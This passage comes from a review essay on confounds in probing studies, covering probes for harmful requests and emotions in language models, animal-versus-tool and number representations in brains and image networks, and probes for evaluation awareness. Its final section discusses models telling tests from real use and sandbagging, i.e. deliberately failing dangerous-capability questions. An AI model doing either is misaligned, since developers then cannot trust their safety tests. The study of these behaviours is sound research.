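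A probe can have low accuracy on new data because its threshold is in the wrong place, even if it still scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones. AUROC would show this. Wang and colleagues report only accuracies, but their figures allow a rough check. The Llama 3.1 8B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 42% of AdvBench, 29% of HarmBench and 14% of the harmless Dolly requests, so some of what it had learned carried over. The 70B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged about 0.5% of each harmful benchmark and 5.4% of Dolly. It was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless request as a harmful one, and changing the threshold would not fix that. The probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions. It would then miss the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, most of which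 are instructions.

Wang and colleagues also ran a surface-only baseline, a naive Bayes classifier. It counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and the harmless training requests, and adds up the evidence from the words of a new request:

score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

A positive score means "harmful". They ran it on single words and on sequences of two or three words (n-grams). Without access to a language model, it reached 84% to 100% accuracy on held-out requests from the training datasets, and more than 95% for most pairs of datasets. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore no evidence that the probes relied on anything other than vocabulary. The result does not prove that they relied on vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

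The more direct test used matched texts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Depending on the model and dataset, the probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to remove the phrasing of the original requests while keeping the new, harmless meaning, and the probes classified most of these correctly. The table gives accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set. For the last two columns, the correct answer is always "harmless".

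| Model | Dataset | Original requests | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

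The rewrites are not perfect controls. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to use harmless words that sound or look like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some rewrites are probably closer to nonsense than to ordinary requests, and a probe may classify nonsense unpredictably. But oddness alone would not easily explain why the probes err so consistently towards "harmful". Wang and colleagues also paraphrased the harmless rewrites but not the harmful originals, so the experiment does not show whether the probes would still detect a harmful request in the new phrasing. The poor results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that they often would not.

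Individual words also affected the probes. XSTest is a set of questions that includes harmless ones with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless questions.

Probes on the first layer did nearly as well as those on later layers, with 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar datasets, and their accuracy collapsed in the same way on AdvBench. Changing the classifier also made little difference, as logistic regression and a small neural network got only 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites right. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments do not support so broad a claim, because all the classifiers learned from the same unmatched requests and so had the same cues. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from their own harmless rewrites could not use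 sentence structure, because it would be the same in both. Wang and colleagues do not report such a probe.

The failures also do not show that the models lack a representation of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones in Alpaca and Dolly. The models must therefore compute something that tracks harm across these datasets when asked, though they may not compute it when they only read a request. The reported comparison also leaves out the harmless rewrites and the XSTest questions, so the models' answers may depend partly on alarming words too. The study does establish that a probe trained on unmatched sets will tend to learn their surface differences, whatever else the activations contain.

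### Emotion without emotion words

Research on emotion has the same problem with vocabulary. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, located emotion representations in specific parts of several models. According to Keeman, the texts in that study and in the other recent studies of emotion in language models state the emotion explicitly.

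Removing emotion words from the texts is not enough if they remain elsewhere in the prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events without emotion words. They then had Llama 3.2 3B respond to each description six times, with instructions such as "Always reply in anger". To get a direction for each emotion, they subtracted the average over the six versions, which removes everything the versions share. The six prompts still differ in one word, the name of the emotion, although a lay summary of the paper concludes that any remaining difference "can only be attributed to the emotion mechanism itself". A linear probe could tell the six emotions apart perfectly at the first layer, as one would expect if that layer had just passed along the identity of this word. Adding the directions to the model's activations does change the tone of its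 replies, but the directions may encode an instruction about style.

The emotion stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may contain cues subtler than the name of the emotion. A story about anger can omit the word "angry" and still be full of slammed doors and clenched fists. Subtracting the average across emotions removes what all the stories have in common, but not what is typical of the stories about one emotion. Keeman quotes Sofroniew and colleagues' caution that such probes "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

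For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote texts to convey emotion through the situation alone. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a man's photograph and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. The 96 vignettes cover eight emotions, including grief, rage, terror and ecstasy, with three topics per emotion and four vignettes per topic. Another 96 texts on the same topics have no emotional content. For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from an existing collection.

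Keeman ran the texts through six models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without instruction tuning. Linear probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts almost perfectly in all six, with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000, and reached that level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. When Keeman trained linear probes to identify which of the eight emotions a text conveyed, the AUROC was 1 to 7 points lower on the vignettes than on the texts with keywords.

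| Model | Emotional or neutral: layer at which the score levels off | Which emotion: texts with keywords | Which emotion: vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
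| Gemma 2 9B, base | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Keeman infers that an early mechanism detects the presence of emotion and a separate, later one identifies which emotion it is, relying partly on keywords. Activation patching seemed to support this, since activations from a text about one emotion helped the model name a different one. But choosing among eight emotions is harder than detecting whether any emotion is present, so a single mechanism could produce the same pattern of scores if scores on the easier task reached the ceiling first.

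Keeman's main conclusion is that the probes do more than detect emotion words. This is convincing for explicit emotion words, because the vignettes contain hardly any. The probes might still rely on words that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as "urn".

### Could other words explain the perfect scores?

To show that the vignettes are free of lexical cues, Keeman checked them against fixed word lists, with 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions and about 35 each for positive and negative wording. Most vignettes contained none of the emotion terms. However, the probes could use words outside these lists, because they learned from the 192 texts whatever separated the two groups.

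Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, explain why such a mismatch matters. In their example, a participant does conditions A and B once in each of four runs, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. The brain response depends only on order: it is 10 on the first trial and 20 on the second. Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. A researcher then trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. If A came first in the fourth run, it came second in two of the three training runs, so the classifier learns to associate A with high values and gets both test trials wrong. The same happens whichever run she leaves out, so the accuracy is 0%. She checks whether reaction times could be responsible. They follow the same pattern, but she tests them with a t-test, which finds no difference. If she had trained the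 classifier on reaction times, it would also have scored 0%, which would have exposed the problem. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend running the main analysis itself on the suspected confound.

The equivalent check for the vignettes is a bag-of-words classifier trained and tested on the same 192 texts in the same way as the probes. Neither of Keeman's papers reports one. The probes' perfect result would be impressive if this classifier scored 0.6, but we would learn little about emotion from it if the classifier scored 0.98.

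A high score is somewhat suspect when it appears in early layers. Word identity was easier to read from the first layer of ELMo than from the second, and first-layer probes for harmful requests already scored 94% to 98% on data where word counts did about as well. A surface difference between Keeman's two sets of texts would also produce a near-perfect score in early layers. But the model might also recognise emotion that early, since it has already combined words with their neighbours after three to six layers, and recognising that a scene is emotional may be easy.

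Keeman tested one alternative explanation, that the probe might have detected vivid writing, because the neutral texts were flatter and more procedural than the vignettes. Keeman wrote 24 vivid neutral texts of similar length and gave them to a probe already trained on the smallest instruction-tuned model. The probe assigned them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, against 0.999 for the vignettes, and classified none of them as emotional. This is good evidence that the probe was not detecting vividness. But the new texts describe subjects such as spectrometer calibration, tidal flats and canal locks, and by design they have no human stakes or relationships. A probe that responded to words about families, illness and money would also have given them low scores. At the earliest layer, where Keeman considers the probe effectively a bag-of-words classifier, the average probability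 was 0.32, so the words alone already pointed towards "neutral" for most of the new texts.

Keeman's second set of texts, AIPsy-Affect, has much closer controls. It contains 480 items: 192 vignettes without emotion words, a matched neutral version of each, 48 vignettes of moderate intensity and 48 vivid neutral texts. The vignettes cover the same eight emotions in six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or medical failure. In one pair, a man looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, the balance is zero and his brother's signature is on the withdrawal form. In the neutral version, the balance has grown by four percent and the brother co-signed the original account. The two versions have the same people and most of the same objects, and they are 82 and 81 words long.

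Even this pair differs in surface features. The emotional version has eight sentences and the neutral one has six, because the emotional version ends with three very short sentences about picking up a phone and putting it down. A clinical psychologist wrote all the texts alone, and if they tend to use shorter sentences in tense scenes, a probe could rely on sentence length. The vocabulary differs too: "thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" appear only in the emotional version, and "sorted", "deposits" and "automatic" only in the neutral one.

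AIPsy-Affect includes no new probe results, but Keeman ran three existing language tools on it. One of them, VADER, scores a text by looking up how positive or negative its words are. It scored the emotional vignettes as significantly more negative than the neutral versions. The size of this difference is easier to judge as an AUROC, which can be calculated from the published Mann–Whitney U statistic. U counts the pairs in which the emotional text has the higher score, here 11,500.5 of the 192 × 192 = 36,864 possible pairs, or 31%. The emotional text has the lower score in the other 69%, so VADER separates the two sets with an AUROC of 0.69. The most sophisticated of the three tools, a neural network trained to recognise emotions in Reddit comments, gets 0.73 by the same calculation.

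Keeman points out that none of the strongly positive or negative words in these texts, such as "wrong", "death" and "died", names an emotion. VADER also scores six of the eight emotions in the wrong direction, with amazement negative and grief slightly positive. Both points are good evidence that the texts do not contain emotion keywords, but they do not show that word choice is balanced between the two sets. An AUROC of 0.69 from a word list not fitted to these texts suggests that it is not, and a classifier trained on them could well do better.

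It is debatable whether words like "died" are a confound. The same question arises with texforms, about curvature and animals. Death is a reason for grief, and a reader can reasonably infer grief from an urn. But adding up the associations of single words is much simpler than working out what has happened to whom, and "detects emotional significance from context" suggests that the network does the latter.

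The imperfect results on the eight emotions may be better evidence than the perfect ones. All the vignettes are emotional and have the same author, so the probes are less likely to tell the emotions apart by vividness or by the general style of emotional scenes. Keeman also tested the probes trained on the vignettes on the 80 texts from the existing collection, which other people had written, and the probes identified the emotions with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. One author's sentence rhythm could hardly explain that result, but the probes could still be relying on situational vocabulary, since people who write about grief tend to mention death whether or not they name the feeling.

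Pairs of texts with exactly the same words would test whether a probe relies only on word choice. "He thought she had died, but she was asleep" describes relief, and "He thought she was asleep, but she had died" describes grief. A bag-of-words classifier must give both sentences the same score, however it was trained. A probe that distinguished many such pairs would be using more than word choice, provided the pairs varied in construction, because in this pair the last word alone is enough to tell relief from grief.

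## Crossing category with appearance in brains and image networks

A factorial design varies both category and shape and includes every combination: round animals, elongated animals, round tools and elongated tools. If the four groups are the same size, category doesn't predict shape, so a researcher can measure the effect of each on the response. Matching two sets of images on shape wouldn't let her measure the effect of shape.

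### Main effects and interactions

Brain researchers also had reason to want factorial designs because a single subtraction cannot test pure insertion, the assumption that adding one process leaves the others unchanged. Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argued in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* that a factorial design can test this assumption.

Suppose participants look at coloured shapes or at recognisable objects, and either name what they see (the colour or the object) or don't. The average responses of some brain region, in invented units, are:

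| | Without naming | With naming |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 10 | 10 |
| Objects | 12 | 18 |

A researcher who ran only the bottom row would subtract 12 from 18 and attribute the difference of 6 to retrieving names. The top row shows that retrieving a name adds nothing when there is no object to recognise. The four means give three results:

- main effect of objects: (12 + 18)/2 − (10 + 10)/2 = 5
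- main effect of naming: (10 + 18)/2 − (10 + 12)/2 = 3
- interaction: (18 − 12) − (10 − 10) = 6

If pure insertion held, naming would add the same amount in both rows and the interaction would be 0. Here the interaction is 6, because naming adds 6 in one row and 0 in the other. The main effect of naming is the average of the two, 3, which is not the effect in either row.

Friston and colleagues found this kind of pattern in inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. The region's response to recognisable objects depended strongly on whether participants were also retrieving the objects' names, although retrieving names alone did not activate it. They concluded that the region helps retrieve names when people name objects. Price, Moore and Friston later used the same kind of design in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (1997)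 to find what several tasks have in common and what is specific to each.

An interaction can also come from the scale of measurement. Suppose two processes each add 1 to a baseline of 1, so the true activity in the four conditions is 1, 2, 2 and 3, with no interaction. If the recorded signal is the square of the activity, the researcher measures 1, 4, 4 and 9, and the interaction is (9 − 4) − (4 − 1) = 2. Henson (2011), in *A comment on Sternberg (2011)*, warns that if measurements and processes may be nonlinear, even an interaction in which an effect changes direction cannot show whether more than one module is involved. Researchers can read an artificial network's activations directly, but the network applies nonlinear functions to them, so the size of an interaction can change from one layer to the next.

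The same arithmetic reveals confounds. Suppose a unit responds only to shape, and its response is 10 to round objects and 4 to elongated ones. In a collection of photographs where 80% of the animals and 20% of the tools are round, its average response is 8.8 to animals and 5.2 to tools, so it seems selective for animals. In a crossed set, it averages 7 for both. The main effect of category is 0 and the main effect of shape is 6.

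A main effect of category can also be misleading. A unit that responds with 10 to round animals and 4 to everything else has main effects of 3 for both category and shape, and an interaction of 6. Reporting only the category effect would hide the fact that the unit responds the same way to elongated animals as to tools.

### Animals and tools of the same shape

Animals tend to be curvier than tools, and tools more elongated, so brain regions that respond more strongly to one category might be responding to shape. He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, separated category from shape with a crossed set of 512 greyscale images. They chose 16 animals and 16 tools, half of each round and half elongated, and found 16 pictures of each. The round tools included a steering wheel and a coil of rope, and the elongated animals included a penguin. They also filtered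 the images to leave either coarse, blurred shapes (low spatial frequencies) or fine detail (high spatial frequencies), because earlier work suggested that animal and tool regions might also differ in their responses to spatial frequency. Twenty people viewed the images in an fMRI scanner.

To check whether animals and tools still differed in visual layout, He and colleagues computed gist statistics. They filtered each image for 8 orientations at 4 spatial frequencies, divided each of the 32 results into a 4 × 4 grid, and averaged the energy in each square, which gives 512 numbers per image. These numbers describe roughly where the edges are, how they are oriented and how fine they are. If gist distinguished animals from tools, two animals would have more similar numbers than an animal and a tool.

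The difference was not significant in any of four tests, with p between 0.16 and 0.92. He and colleagues took this to mean that there was no systematic difference, an inference that Sassenhagen and Alday criticise in studies of word lists. The t statistics are more informative because every test used the same number of image pairs. They ranged from −0.1 to −1.4 for category and from −11.4 to −22.7 for shape. Any remaining difference in gist between animals and tools was therefore small compared with the difference between round and elongated things. All four values for category were slightly negative, though, which is the direction a confound would produce.

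He and colleagues chose the brain regions using a separate scan, called a localizer. If researchers pick the points in the brain that respond most to animals and then measure the preference for animals in the same data, they will find one even in pure noise. The localizer used 60 other animals and 60 other tools whose shapes varied naturally, and it identified four regions that preferred animals and two that preferred tools. Since shape and category were correlated in the localizer, some of these regions might actually have preferred round or elongated things, in which case their category preference would have disappeared in the crossed images.

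The category preference remained in all six regions. The F statistic, which compares an effect with its variability across participants, was between 45 and 124 for category, where anything above about 4.5 is significant. Shape had a significant effect only in the two tool regions, where the F values were below 6 and the effects went in opposite directions. All four animal regions also showed an interaction, with a larger preference for animals in the fine-detail images than in the blurred ones. The main results held in a second experiment with 20 other people and a different task.

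Decoders could still read shape and spatial frequency, as well as category, from the patterns of activity in every region, though they usually read category best. The patterns also suggest a narrower description of these regions than "distinguishes animals from tools". In the animal regions, different animals produced similar patterns, but different tools did not. The tool regions showed the reverse, more clearly in the second experiment than in the first.

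These findings are compatible with the texform results of Long and colleagues. The response does not depend on the viewer recognising the object or on a difference in overall shape. Fur, eyes and legs could still drive it, because gist averages over large squares of the image and captures little of such detail. He and colleagues suggest that categorising something as an animal may require knowledge of combinations such as a head, a body and four limbs.

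### Shape and category in image networks

Image-recognition networks might also sort objects by shape when they appear to sort them by category. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two sets of images that cross shape with category. Set A, from *Using neural distance to predict reaction time* (Ritchie and Op de Beeck, 2019), has 32 images of compact, blob-like pets and vegetables and long, bar-like insects and tools. Set B has 54 images, one for each combination of six categories and nine shapes.

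Their check on gist was stricter than a comparison of average distances. For Set A, they trained a linear classifier to tell animals from other things using the gist statistics of only the bar-like images, then tested it on the blob-like ones, and vice versa. If gist distinguished animals from other things in the same way for both shapes, the classifier would succeed. Its accuracy was 37.5%, against 50% by chance. When it predicted shape instead, its accuracy was 87.5%. For Set B, with six options and chance at about 17%, accuracy was 10% for category and 69% for shape.

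A score of 37.5% is below chance, but it is 12 images out of 32, and guessing would score that low or lower about one time in ten. A more serious limitation is that the classifier can only find differences that carry over from one shape to the other, so the test can detect a main effect of category but not an interaction between category and shape. If animals had more vertical edges than other things among the bars and fewer among the blobs, gist would differ between the categories within each shape, and this test would miss it.

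Zeman and colleagues showed both sets to four networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes: CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet50. People had arranged the same images on a screen by similarity, once by shape and once by category. At each layer, Zeman and colleagues correlated the distances between the network's responses with the distances in these arrangements, using a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA).

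Shape was present from the first layer in most cases, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.24 for Set A and 0.24 to 0.36 for Set B. Category stayed around or below the threshold of significance through most of each network and rose in the last few layers. The correlations at the final layer were:

| Network | Set A: shape | Set A: category | Set B: shape | Set B: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
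| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The late rise in the category correlation partly makes up for the weakness in the gist check. The early layers of such networks act much like the filters behind gist, so any difference in gist between the categories should have produced the correlation there. The claim that these networks encode category as well as shape therefore holds up, if shape means overall outline. The networks also retain shape information at the final layer, where shape still had the higher correlation in four of the eight comparisons.

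The late rise is easy to overinterpret. The final layer has one output for each of the 1,000 classes the network learned, so we would expect category to appear there. Neither set controls for surface texture, and Zeman and colleagues note that such networks rely more on local detail than people do. A network could therefore place pets near insects and away from tools partly because of their surface texture.

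Set A also shows that viewers' judgements of shape and category can correlate even when the images were designed to cross the two. The four people who arranged the set by shape tended to put animals near animals, and their judgements of shape and category correlated at 0.48. Zeman and colleagues had to remove this overlap statistically. In Set B, which 16 people arranged, the correlation was 0.006.

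The human brain showed a similar progression for the same images. From the first visual area, V1, to the front of ventral temporal cortex (VTC), which supports object recognition, the correlation with shape fell and the correlation with category rose. With Set B, though, the correlation with category was not significantly stronger than the correlation with shape, even at the front. Ritchie and Op de Beeck also looked for signs that the brain uses category information. People judged faster whether an animal could move by itself when the response to it in lateral occipital cortex lay further from a decoder's boundary between animate and inanimate, with an average correlation of −0.58. For inanimate things, the correlation was only −0.12 and not significant.

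### Mugs that look like cows

In all of these sets, the animals differ from the tools in appearance as well as category. *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy, Unlike Human Behavior* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) separated being an animal from looking like one. Its stimuli were nine groups of three images, each with an animal, an ordinary object and an object made to look like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. A response should group the cow mug with the mug if it reflects animacy, and with the cow if it reflects appearance.

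This design has three of the four cells of a full factorial design. The missing cell is living animals that look like objects. Comparing cows with cow mugs shows the effect of animacy among things that look like animals, and comparing cow mugs with ordinary mugs shows the effect of appearance among things that are not alive. The interaction between animacy and appearance cannot be calculated without the fourth cell, but the groupings that the two predict correlate at only 0.07, so the design can distinguish them.

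When people freely arranged the images by similarity, their arrangements correlated more strongly with animacy (0.66) than with appearance (0.41). The final layers of VGG-19 and GoogLeNet also correlated with animacy (0.73 and 0.55), but their correlations with appearance were close to 0.

In fMRI data from 16 people, Bracci and colleagues found that VTC patterns for the cow mug resembled those for the cow more than those for the mug. The appearance grouping also predicted the patterns better than the animacy grouping in both the front and back halves of VTC. Both results held even when participants had to report whether each picture showed a living animal, which meant answering "no" to the cow mug. The front half still distinguished animals from their lookalikes to some extent. V1 patterns matched neither grouping, which makes a simple low-level explanation unlikely.

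A region that still prefers animals when outline no longer predicts category may still be responding to eyes, faces and limbs. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* supports this interpretation. It separated an animal's place in the taxonomic hierarchy from its resemblance to human faces and bodies, and found that resemblance explained what had looked like a continuous scale of animacy.

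The networks' result also has more than one possible interpretation. Bracci and colleagues matched the mug and the cow mug on size, material and function, so both mugs are glossy and the cow is not. A network could therefore separate living things from objects by grouping images by material, without representing animacy. The triads rule out animal shape as the explanation for the networks' grouping, but they don't separate material from animacy.

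Later work suggests that the difference between brains and networks is not due to feedback, which the brain has and these networks lack. Using EEG, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) found in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex* that the brain's earliest distinguishing response to a lookalike already resembles its response to an animal. The signal that the lookalike is an object is weaker and comes later. The bias therefore seems to arise on the first pass through the visual system, without feedback.

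Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tried to produce the bias in networks. They examined networks with recurrent connections, with more sensitivity to faces and bodies, with a preference for shape over texture, and with training that involved language, among other changes. Only explicit training on objects that resemble animals produced the bias. A network's reliance on texture may contribute to its grouping of a cow mug with a mug, but making it rely more on shape is not enough to make it group the cow mug with a cow.

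### Units that seem to count

Number is harder to isolate than category because adding dots to an image always changes something else. The total area of the dots grows if each dot stays the same size, and keeping the total area constant means making each dot smaller. If the dots stay within the same outline, they also end up closer together. No single set of images can hold all these properties constant, but a researcher can use several sets with different confounds and look for responses to number that are the same in all of them.

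Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, crossed number with appearance in images they showed to a network they had trained only to recognise objects in photographs. Each image contained 1 to 30 items and belonged to one of three sets. The standard set had dots of about the same size in random positions. The second set kept the dots' total area at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between them nearly constant. The third set used varied shapes, placed inside a pentagon of fixed circumference when there were more than four items. Each set had seven images for each of 16 numbers, which made 336 images in total.

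In the standard set, total area grows with number, from about 150 pixels for one dot to about 4,600 for 30. A unit that responded to total area would therefore change its response with number in that set, but not in the set with constant area. This difference is an interaction between number and set. To detect such interactions, Nasr and colleagues ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests for main effects and interactions, on each unit in the last layer before classification. They called a unit number-selective if it had a significant main effect of number (p < 0.01) but no significant effect of set or interaction.

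Nasr and colleagues found 3,601 such units out of 37,632, or 9.6%. Each had a preferred number and responded less the further the count was from it, much like neurons in monkeys. They then trained a small second network on the responses of these units to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new images, where chance is 50%. They concluded that a sense of number can arise as a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

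Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more images. With 20 images per combination instead of 7, only about 2% of units counted as number-selective, and with 80 images none did. They also ran the original test on an untrained network with random weights, where 12.8% of units counted as number-selective, more than in the trained network.

Zhang and Wu blame the small number of images relative to the number of units, and conclude that the number sense was never there. They are only partly right. If no unit had responded systematically to the images, a threshold of p < 0.01 would have let through about 376 units, roughly a tenth of the number found, so chance alone cannot explain the rest. The weak point is the requirement that two of the tests not be significant. With seven images per combination, the test can miss differences in how a unit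 responds to the three sets, while with 80, even a trivial difference becomes significant and disqualifies the unit.

The fall to zero therefore shows that the type of display had at least some effect on every unit, but not that every unit responded mainly to something other than number. Testing that would require effect sizes, such as how much of a unit's variation comes from number and how much from the display. Zhang and Wu's positive control still suggests a real difference between the object-recognition network and a network of the same design trained to classify images by number. In the number-trained network, 68% of units qualified on the original criterion. About 60% still qualified with 100 images per combination, while no units in the object-recognition network did.

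The result from the untrained network is harder to reconcile with the original claim. If random weights produce as many number-selective units as training does, learning to recognise objects cannot be what produces them. Others accept this but draw a different conclusion than Zhang and Wu do. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which keeps the values but destroys what the network has learned. They also found units tuned to number, and suggest this may help explain why newborn animals can estimate quantities. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* likewise attributes the number sense to mechanisms inherent in the visual system, and cites work on both trained and untrained networks.

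A simple mechanism could make such units common. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, work on trained and untrained networks has shown that number tuning can result from adding the activity of units that respond more as number rises to that of units that respond less. Suppose one unit responds to 2, 10 and 30 dots with 2, 8 and 10, and another responds with 10, 8 and 2. A unit that adds them gets 12, 16 and 12, so it appears tuned to 10 dots. However, Nasr and colleagues found few units in the last layers of their network whose activity steadily rose or fell with number, and when they removed these, the tuned units remained.

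A unit that passes the strict test on one set of displays may fail it on another. Zhang and Wu's number-trained network classified 95.6% of new images correctly when they resembled its training images. When item sizes varied 50% more, accuracy fell to 64.2%, although the network remained accurate for 1, 2 and 4 items. With 100 of these images per combination, none of its units still qualified as number-selective.

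With photographs, the network also has to separate the objects from the background before it can register how many there are. In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, a trained AlexNet and an untrained network differed on such images. The trained network encoded number across groups of units, which the study attributes to its training on photographs, although that training did not involve counting.

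## Crossing factors in language models to separate evaluation from format and truth from negation

Texts have confounds, much as pictures of animals tend to contain curved shapes. Benchmark questions often come with lettered options and real users' requests rarely do, so a network that seems to detect a test may only be responding to the layout. True sentences also tend to be sentences people are likely to write. Researchers can break these links by adding the missing combinations, such as a user's request laid out as an exam question, or a true sentence that contains "not".

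### Do models register that they are being tested?

Developers test a language model before release, partly to learn whether it would do anything dangerous. The results mean little if the model behaves differently in real use. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. A model with this ability might behave better during the test, or deliberately fail questions about dangerous skills, which is called sandbagging. Asking a model whether it is being tested is unreliable because the question itself suggests a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for evidence of this awareness in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B.

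Nguyen and colleagues built their preferred probe from pairs of very short exchanges. In one pair, the user asks whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, with the options (A) Yes and (B) No. The answer is "(A)" in one version and "(B)" in the other. The researchers balanced the two letters across their training data so that the letter alone could not predict the label. They used the difference in mean activations between "test" and "deployment" (real use) answers as the probe's direction. They then scored a new prompt by its average projection onto this direction over all tokens (words or pieces of words).

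Nguyen and colleagues built directions from several training sets at each of the model's 80 layers and tested them on a dataset of prompts from both evaluations and real use. The yes-or-no direction reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23. Prompt length alone reached 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. They then applied the probe to four collections of prompts used to study deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one collection as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. They concluded that the model represents the difference between testing and deployment, and that it may already represent safety tests as artificial.

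The baselines show that neither length nor special characters alone can explain the score. They do not rule out vocabulary or other aspects of layout, so the comparison does not establish Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the probe learned "meaningful evaluation awareness features". Their inspection of the prompts suggests that the probe used layout, since the prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. It also mistook some real users' maths questions for tests when the questions resembled benchmark problems. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layer using the same dataset on which they report the AUROC. This favours the trained direction over the random one, which they tried only at that layer, but the gap is probably too large for the choice of layer to explain.

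The direction also had little effect on sandbagging. When Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the end of the prompt recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model does not use this representation to sandbag on these questions. The prompt already told the model to underperform, so there was little need for it to use the representation.

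### User requests laid out as exam questions

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the purpose of a prompt, which the paper calls its context, with its format. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and drew the four groups of prompts from these sources:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and arithmetic | ShareGPT requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems |
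| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | ShareGPT requests as users wrote them |

ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote the requests that suited a benchmark format, with instructions to preserve the original task and not mention an evaluation.

Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast, 1,076 benchmark questions against 1,076 free-form user requests of similar length, and tested this standard probe on the other two groups without training it on them. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four groups and tested it on held-out prompts from each. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of 32.

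| Probe | Benchmark format, evaluation | Free-form, evaluation | Benchmark format, deployment | Free-form, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

Someone who had only the two usual groups would see 98.8% and 0.0% for the standard probe, and might report a nearly perfect detector of evaluation. All four groups together give its main effects and interaction, in percentage points:

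- format: (98.8 + 94.5)/2 − (0.0 + 0.0)/2 = 96.65
- context: (98.8 + 0.0)/2 − (94.5 + 0.0)/2 = 2.15
- interaction: (98.8 − 94.5) − (0.0 − 0.0) = 4.3

Format therefore accounts for about 97 points and context for about 2. The same calculation for the probe trained on all four groups almost reverses the result:

- format: (98.5 + 7.2)/2 − (100.0 + 0.0)/2 = 2.85
- context: (98.5 + 100.0)/2 − (7.2 + 0.0)/2 = 95.65
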